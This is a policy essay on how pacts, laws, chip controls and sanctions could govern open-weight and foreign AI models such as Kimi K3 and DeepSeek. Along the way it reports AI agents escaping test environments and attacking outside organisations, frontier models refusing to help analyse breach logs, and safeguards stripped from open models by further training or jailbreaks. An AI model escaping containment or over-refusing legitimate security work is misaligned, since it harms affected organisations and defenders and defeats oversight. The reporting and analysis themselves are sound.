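
Open weights help defenders as well. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that American frontier models blocked parts of Hugging Face's analysis of a recent breach because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with an open Chinese model on its own computers.

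A rule could apply to an open-weight model at four points.

| Point | Who controls it | A pact works if | A law works if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer | The developer has signed | The developer is within the jurisdiction and the law covers its model |
| Hosting | Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope | The site agrees to remove files | The site is within the jurisdiction |
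| Running the model | Cloud firms, businesses and anyone else with enough hardware | They have signed | They are within the jurisdiction and the state can find out what they run |
| Modification | Anyone with a copy and some computing power | The modifier has signed, which is unlikely | The law gives modifiers duties and the state can identify them |

### Following an American release

If an American company in a pact plans to publish the weights of a new model, testing before release matters more than it would for a closed model, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The company should test altered versions of the model as well as the original, since attackers will alter it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so before release.

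A pact could require its members to run such tests and to hold back weights that fail. Tse and colleagues offer a design it could adopt, which sorts models into three zones. Developers may release green models in full, must restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and must suspend the release of red ones. Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because safeguards may not last.

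A law could impose the same duties on a company that had signed no pact, but American law does little of this yet. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and training gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of that. The federal review agreed in August reportedly covers only closed models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. A licensing scheme like the MONITOR Act's would at least apply at the right moment, if it covered open weights.

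Outsiders complicate the test because, if a Chinese model with the same dangerous skill is already available, the American company can argue that its own release adds almost no risk. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for a single release but warn that small increases in risk add up over many releases. Each release by an outsider also gives members of a pact another reason to relax their own restrictions.

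After the company publishes its model, hosting sites can still remove the files, which makes the model harder to find and will stop some casual users. But at gpt-oss's rate of 3 million downloads a month, the model would already have been downloaded about a million times by the tenth day, although some people download a model many times. Hugging Face, which hosts an enormous number of models, can also struggle to identify those that break its policies, according to Casper and colleagues. Users also upload modified copies, often without the original's restrictions on use.

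Researchers are working on ways to recognise such copies. Some hide a signature in the weights, and others compare two models' weights to judge whether one was derived from the other. Both methods would help a site that wanted to comply with a pact or a law, but a determined person can defeat them.

When a model is too large for most people's own machines, it is better to apply rules to cloud firms. A firm that runs the model and sells its answers can see the requests and refuse suspicious ones, but a firm that only rents out chips usually sees much less. The cloud companies could agree to check their customers' identities, and Congress could require it of those that declined. Neither the agreement nor the law would affect someone who owns the hardware, and gpt-oss-120b can run on a single data-centre chip.

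Once a company has published a model's weights, an order to the company would come too late, because it can no longer switch the model off for everyone. By contrast, Anthropic responded to the June export controls by switching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for all users, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

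A developer's licence can forbid users to remove a model's safeguards, and a pact could require its members to use such a licence. But the people most likely to remove safeguards for a bad purpose probably won't respect it. A law can do more because it can impose duties directly on people who modify models. The European Union has tried to decide which of them should have such duties.

### The European rules on open models

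The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A provider normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models don't have to write the documentation, and foreign providers of open models don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. They all still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

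To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission (2025) interprets this strictly in its guidelines, and a licence that requires some users to negotiate separate commercial terms may not qualify. Kimi K3's licence includes such a requirement, so Moonshot may not get the exemption even though anyone can download the model.

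The exemption also ends when a model has systemic risk, which roughly means that it is among the most capable models and could do large-scale harm. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models, open or not, must notify the EU's AI Office, evaluate the model, test it against attack, and report serious incidents. DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss-120b both fall below the 10²⁵ threshold, so these duties would apply to them only if the Commission designated each one individually.

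In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the act. They mainly concerned matters such as when the duties for high-risk systems begin, and did not include a change to the open-model exemption.

Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

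This is a sensible test of who has built something new, but a poor test of who has made a model dangerous. Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $3,000, and a chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second rents for $2 an hour. The money buys about 5 × 10²¹ operations, and a third of 10²⁵ is roughly six hundred times that. A company like Cursor, which according to Slashdot built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi, could become a provider if its own training was extensive enough, even if the result was no more dangerous than the original.

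Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission judges each case on its facts, so it can still decide that a smaller modification changed the systemic risk significantly, but it would first have to find whoever made the modification. The original developer generally keeps its own duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has excluded that market, a company that builds the model into a product sold in the EU takes on those duties, and regulators can deal with that company instead.

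### Following Kimi K3

For Kimi K3, the first point has passed. Moonshot had not joined any American pact, and American law could not have required it to test the model before release. China's government could have required testing, and it may restrict later releases. In July, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights.

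Chinese developers can also hold back voluntarily. In August 2026 Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model, citing its potential for misuse. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through servers, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI had promised a safety framework in Seoul but had not published one by December 2025, according to METR. In November 2026 it and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, issued the framework by Tse and colleagues.

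A staged release gives defenders some warning, but the weights still become public. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, probably GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

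At the second point, Congress could order Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3, or the company could remove it voluntarily. If several sites agreed to remove it, they would face the antitrust rules on joint refusals to deal. ModelScope, based in China, would have no reason to follow. People who already had the files could keep and share them.

American law has most reach at the third point, over cloud firms and businesses in the United States. Foundation Capital reports that Chinese open models accounted for more than 60 per cent of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026, up from under 10 per cent at the start of 2025. A rule at this point would therefore affect a lot of ordinary business. It would also be hard to enforce completely because, as the House committee says, somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products,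 so a company may not know that it is using that model.

At the fourth point, an American law could punish someone in the United States for publishing a dangerous version of K3, but not someone in a country that declined to help. The House report describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public accounts, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule for American businesses would not have prevented these attacks.

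### The dispute of July 2026

American officials considered such a rule anyway. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the Trump administration had tried in 2025 to discourage the use of Chinese open models, and the arrival of Kimi K3 revived the effort. Officials had discussed several measures:

- The Commerce Department could add more Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence.
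- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could warn companies about Chinese developers.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four. Just Security adds that the proposals in 2026 included declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, and banning the use of those models in government systems.

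The officials objected mainly to distillation and dependence. On distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that he supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP", as TechRadar reported. On dependence, the House committee later compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

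On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI soon joined, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories argue that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, keep competition alive, and give customers control of their own data. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

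But the signers don't think prohibition is the right response. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers find flaws in open models that a closed company might miss or hide. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a failure in one could affect a large part of the economy. The signers also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, though *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* doesn't mention China.

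Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. On 27 July Amodei replied, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which could happen whether or not American businesses use that government's models. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban on business use would not help there either, he wrote, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

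Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

He also disputes the signers' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where defences take years to prepare. Their claim is stronger for software, which defenders can patch.

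Foundation Capital, which backs start-ups that use open models, objects that Anthropic's demands "amount to something close" to a ban. This is partly true. If the government could block models that failed its test, it would in effect ban some open models, and open models would fail more often because testers could not count on their safeguards. But models without dangerous capabilities would pass, whereas a ban based on country of origin would block even those if they came from a banned country.

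Amodei is right that a ban on business use would do little against attackers. It would do more to reduce dependence, which worries the House committee more than it worries him. The demand for global testing is harder to meet, because American and British testers cannot delay the release of a Chinese open model without Beijing's help. They can examine the model as soon as it is out, as they did with K3, and warn defenders about what it can do.

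The administration backed off for the time being after companies protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the *New York Times*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that by mid-October the administration had added no Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over the distillation claims. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that it runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models, avoiding a new restriction that might anger industry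 or Beijing.

### Safeguards that survive release

No developer has yet built safeguards that nobody can remove. When developers add protections to a finished model, outside testers have usually been able to remove them with little additional training, even when the developers designed them to resist removal. If permanent safeguards existed, a pact or law could require them, which would solve much of this problem.

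Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start looks more promising. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed material relevant to biological weapons from their models' training text, then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this further training, far more than models protected by earlier methods had. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, although it removed many harmless documents too.

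Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, describe its limits. A model can still answer questions about a subject it never learned if someone gives it a textbook. Even thousands of training steps may cost an attacker little money. OpenAI also tried filtering for gpt-oss, but it proved ineffective, so the details of the method seem to matter.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) casts doubt on the main result. The same information can be arranged in different ways inside a model, and the arrangement affects how quickly further training changes the model's behaviour. The researchers reproduced the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model with little effort by changing only this arrangement. Filtering may therefore add little or no resistance of its own. A regulator who certified models by how many training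 steps they withstood could approve one that still contained all the dangerous information.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the dangerous knowledge but confine it to removable parts of the model. During training, text about virology, for example, mainly changes a small module set aside for that subject. A developer could sell vetted laboratories access to the complete model on its own servers and publish a version without the module. The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code in a model with 800 million parameters. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, even after they tried to restore the knowledge.

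Amodei cited this work in his reply as a reason to think that open models could become safer. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, compared with a trillion in Meituan's model. The team hasn't yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

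All these methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out most of virology and still have a useful general model, but the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it. A model without them would be a poor programmer, and few companies would want to release one. Safeguards built into the weights are therefore least likely to help with the attacks by AI agents that prompted the calls for a slowdown.

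## Can national law reach a developer abroad?

Suppose Congress required an American licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations anywhere in the world. Moonshot would break American law if it trained such a model in Beijing without one, but American officials could not enter its offices, and no Chinese court would collect the fine. If somebody invented a safeguard that kept working after a model's release, governments would have the same trouble getting foreign developers to use it.

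International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules for someone (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its power to make that person comply (jurisdiction to enforce). The classic case, decided in 1927, arose after the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey arrested the French officer on watch when the steamer reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to apply its criminal law to the collision, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey could punish the officer because he had sailed into its port.

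### Grounds for making a rule

A state may regulate what happens on its territory. The United States may therefore regulate a data centre in Virginia, whoever rents it, and France may regulate a model that a Beijing company sells to customers in Paris.

A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it also forbade Americans, including engineers at Chinese chipmakers, to help make advanced chips there without a licence. Washington could make a similar rule for Americans who work at Moonshot, but not for their Chinese colleagues.

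Finally, some states claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has effects at home. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), foreign aluminium producers had agreed abroad to quotas limiting their exports to the United States. An American appeals court applied the Sherman Act to them because they had intended to affect American imports and had done so. Congress could use the same reasoning to regulate a foreign laboratory whose AI agents attack American hospitals. Other governments often dispute this basis for jurisdiction, since a frontier developer affects almost every country and they could all claim the right to regulate it. American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

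A country may have a good claim to jurisdiction and still achieve little. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the web so that police forces can search them. France's data-protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022, and demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed the original order. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that European law applied to it.

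Governments therefore look for something that a foreign company wants and that they control, such as customers, chips or money.

### Market access under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. It does not apply to a developer in Shenzhen that trains a very large model and offers it only in China.

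A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless it is covered by the exemption for some open models. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that regulators must be able to raise any enforcement question with the representative. A representative who thinks the provider is breaking the act must resign and tell the authorities why. This gives regulators somebody to contact, but the representative may be a small service firm, and the provider's money may be in another country.

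The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which the office would normally use in this order:

1. **Demanding information.** A provider must hand over technical documents and other evidence that it complies.
2. **Evaluating the model.** If the documents are not enough, or the Commission's panel of scientific experts warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
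3. **Requiring measures.** The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which a well-funded developer might choose to pay rather than comply. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

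The act also puts pressure on companies that don't sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply with it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, and Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send the others more requests for information.

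Staffing may limit enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office also prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

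### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, like Moonshot, are based outside the EU, but they have many customers there. Agents from both companies escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered about the incidents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests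 covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

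The investigations could fail because the act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how to classify a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The developer did not intend a real-world test, but there were victims outside the test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, whereas several lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the act. If those lawyers are right, the act will do little about dangers that begin inside a foreign laboratory before release.

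The Commission also asked whether the attacks had hit any organisation based in the EU. An attack on a European company would strengthen the Commission's territorial claim, but would not by itself settle how far the exemption extends.

So far, the EU has obtained answers from two American companies but slowed neither. It might still get binding promises about containment, because the act lets the Commission accept a company's commitments and make them enforceable. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Since August, the Commission has been able to compel a company to grant access to its models.

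Even with large companies, the Commission has to consider how their home governments will react. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A company can also withhold its models from the EU market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU because it found the rules there too unpredictable. It kept developing them and released them elsewhere.

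### Europe, South Korea and DeepSeek

European regulators tested whether they could enforce their rules against a Chinese developer in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular. They used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes what happened.

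Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data. The order was still in force a year later.

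In May, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores or comply with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies kept the apps in their stores because the notices did not bind them.

Greece's regulator got a quicker result with a smaller demand. On 21 May it ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and the company did so a week later. DeepSeek chose Prighter, a Vienna firm whose founder, Andreas Mätzler, also wrote about the AI Office's requests, so he has a commercial interest in companies appointing representatives.

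DeepSeek was far more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted within weeks of its launch there that it had overlooked Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February on the regulator's recommendation. It let users keep their prompts out of training, stopped sending those prompts to another Chinese company and published a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

Christakis and Raj suggest several reasons for the difference. South Korea's regulator had previously ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so its threats were credible. DeepSeek may also have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. It had fewer than 200 employees when the inquiries began, and may have been overwhelmed.

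Companies sometimes apply the strictest market's rules everywhere because running one version is cheaper, a pattern called the Brussels effect. But a year after the launch, DeepSeek still had not given its European users the training opt-out it had built for Koreans. These cases all concerned privacy, and compliance would not have delayed DeepSeek's next model by much. The AI Office has been watching the company's wider risks, according to MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. But R1 was on the market before August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the AI Act.

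### How American chip controls reach foreign factories

A developer can do without European customers, but it can't train a frontier model without many advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators that chips and chipmaking tools are the "most significant, controllable factor" in China's efforts to catch up (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic has an interest in tight controls, but Chinese executives have also complained that they lack chips.

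Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a law on American exports alone would miss them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, American export law covers a chip made abroad if it meets two conditions:

- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.
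- The type of chip and its destination, buyer or use are ones that BIS restricts.

The manufacturer then needs an American licence to ship the chip, even from Taiwan to China. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so they almost always meet the first condition.

In 2020 BIS used a version of this rule against Huawei, which designed its own phone chips and paid the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped deliveries in September. Taiwan had not forbidden the sales, but TSMC needed American machines and customers and would have lost far more by breaking the American rule than by giving up Huawei's orders.

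The rule stretches the usual grounds of jurisdiction, since TSMC is not American and the chips may never enter the United States. Other governments can resist such claims. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver it anyway, and Reagan lifted the restrictions in November. BIS needs allied governments to tolerate its claims and to help where American technology does not give it enough control. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines.

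Other countries can copy the method. In October 2025 China announced a rule for foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce.

### How chips still reach Chinese developers

**Smuggling.** Anthropic cites federal charges that a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips, with far more computing power than Epoch AI found at Horinger.

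Enforcement depends partly on whether officials are willing to pursue a case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on an investigation into chip diversion at Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, because they suspect that American officials mishandled it.

A company cut off from advanced chips may try to get them through another customer. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security told chip manufacturers to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as restricted unless they had evidence otherwise.

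Until November 2026, American law controlled where chips went but mostly did not restrict who used them over the internet. So a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asia this way.

The foreign direct product rule does not cover chips that Chinese factories make with Chinese tools. Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia, but Beijing has encouraged companies to switch to Chinese chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Tighter controls slow developers now but also give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

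BIS issued a new rule in November 2026, written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- A data centre that uses restricted chips needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
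- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.
- Chip manufacturers have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is unrestricted.

The rule covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so Alibaba can't avoid it by renting through an office in Singapore. But a developer could try to rent through a company that hides its real customer or to spread the work over many suppliers. Data centre owners would have to detect this, and they have a financial incentive not to check carefully.

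Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, AIAIAI.FYI reports. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. It expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run finished models abroad.

The effect of a licensing rule also depends on how readily the government grants licences. Chhabra urged the US government in December 2025 not to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Six days later Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

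### Sanctions and procurement bans

The US Treasury's financial sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to invest in it or pay it. Foreign banks often refuse to deal with sanctioned companies too, because the banks need access to dollars.

In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. SenseTime had to postpone a share sale in Hong Kong, but completed it by the end of the month and raised about $740 million, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main investors. It later built large language models. Zhipu also sold shares in Hong Kong, a year after it was put on the Entity List, and kept releasing models.

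American law also limits the president's sanctions powers. In 2020 federal courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok because the main sanctions statute does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". A company that published model weights could make the same argument against an emergency order like the one officials considered in July. Congress can go further. In 2024 it passed a law against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

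A procurement ban is much easier to impose, because a government doesn't need jurisdiction over a foreign developer to stop using its products. After DeepSeek's rise, the US Defense Department, NASA and several American states banned it from official devices or networks, as did Australia, Canada, Belgium and other countries. Christakis and Raj note that the US Department of Energy also banned downloaded open weights, which most other bodies did not ban. Some private companies, including Toyota and the Australian telephone company Telstra, also banned DeepSeek.

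DeepSeek's market share stayed low in North America and Europe. It reached 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, and between 11 and 18 per cent in some African countries, according to Microsoft research cited by Christakis and Raj. The bans probably explain only part of this difference. American chatbots were popular in Western countries before DeepSeek arrived, while OpenAI and its main American rivals do not offer their services in Belarus or Russia.

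CAISI found that worldwide downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj conclude that the regulators had no discernible effect on the company's global growth. But most of the regulators' measures concerned its app, not the downloads CAISI counted, and nobody knows how fast downloads would have grown without those measures.

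### Slowing a developer or keeping out its products

| Lever | What the developer has to want | Effect on its development | Effect on its products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access conditions | Customers in the country | Small, unless it needs the revenue or changes the model for every market | Can make it change the product or leave the market |
| Chip export controls | Advanced foreign chips or chipmaking tools | Slows training and experiments | Leaves fewer chips for serving customers |
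| Financial sanctions | Foreign investors, banks or suppliers | Slows it until domestic money replaces what it has lost | Can stop payments from foreign customers |
| Procurement bans | Government customers | Very small | Keeps the product off official devices |

Of these laws, only chip controls directly slow a foreign developer. The others mostly limit where it can sell. Keeping a product out of a country still protects people there from some harms, such as a chatbot sending their conversations abroad. But if a foreign laboratory builds an AI system that escapes and attacks computers everywhere, a ban on selling the system in Italy would make little difference.

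All these measures work only if the developer wants something the regulating country controls. OpenAI and Anthropic want European customers, and they answered the Commission's questions. DeepSeek cared less about Italy. A laboratory run by China's armed forces would want no foreign customers, investors or app-store listing. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

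A secret training run is even harder to reach, because a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Chip controls still help a little, because they shrink the total supply of chips, which a secret project also needs. But a government can give the project priority over commercial developers, as the United States gave the Manhattan Project priority for scarce materials during the Second World War. A control that delays Moonshot by six months may therefore not delay a military laboratory at all.

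### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese law binds Moonshot and DeepSeek directly. The main rules on public chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China.

A company that offers a service capable of influencing public opinion, such as a popular chatbot, must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator also tests the service before launch. The company must use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' personal information and remove illegal content. The service must uphold "core socialist values". Under technical requirements from February 2024, providers should check that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions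 and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

China is stricter than the United States in one respect, since no US law in force requires official approval before a company launches a chatbot. But the Chinese rules mainly control what people can read, and a developer can evidently satisfy the censors and still release a model that helps criminals. CAISI tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common method for getting round safeguards. Anthropic reports that the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models CAISI used for comparison.

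The *Interim Measures* expressly exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. Moonshot can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally to build the next one without registering it under these rules. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not limit training. China's national AI safety framework discusses loss of control and other extreme dangers, but companies do not have to follow it.

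Chinese law can also prevent a developer from cooperating with a foreign regulator. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a company to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. If this covers the EU's AI Office, a Chinese developer might need approval before answering a request for information. If approval were refused, the developer could avoid an EU fine only by risking a penalty in China.

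Beijing could slow its developers without a new law. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale by the financial company Ant Group that would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. The same government can make the AI developer Moonshot postpone a training run and can send inspectors to check that it complies.
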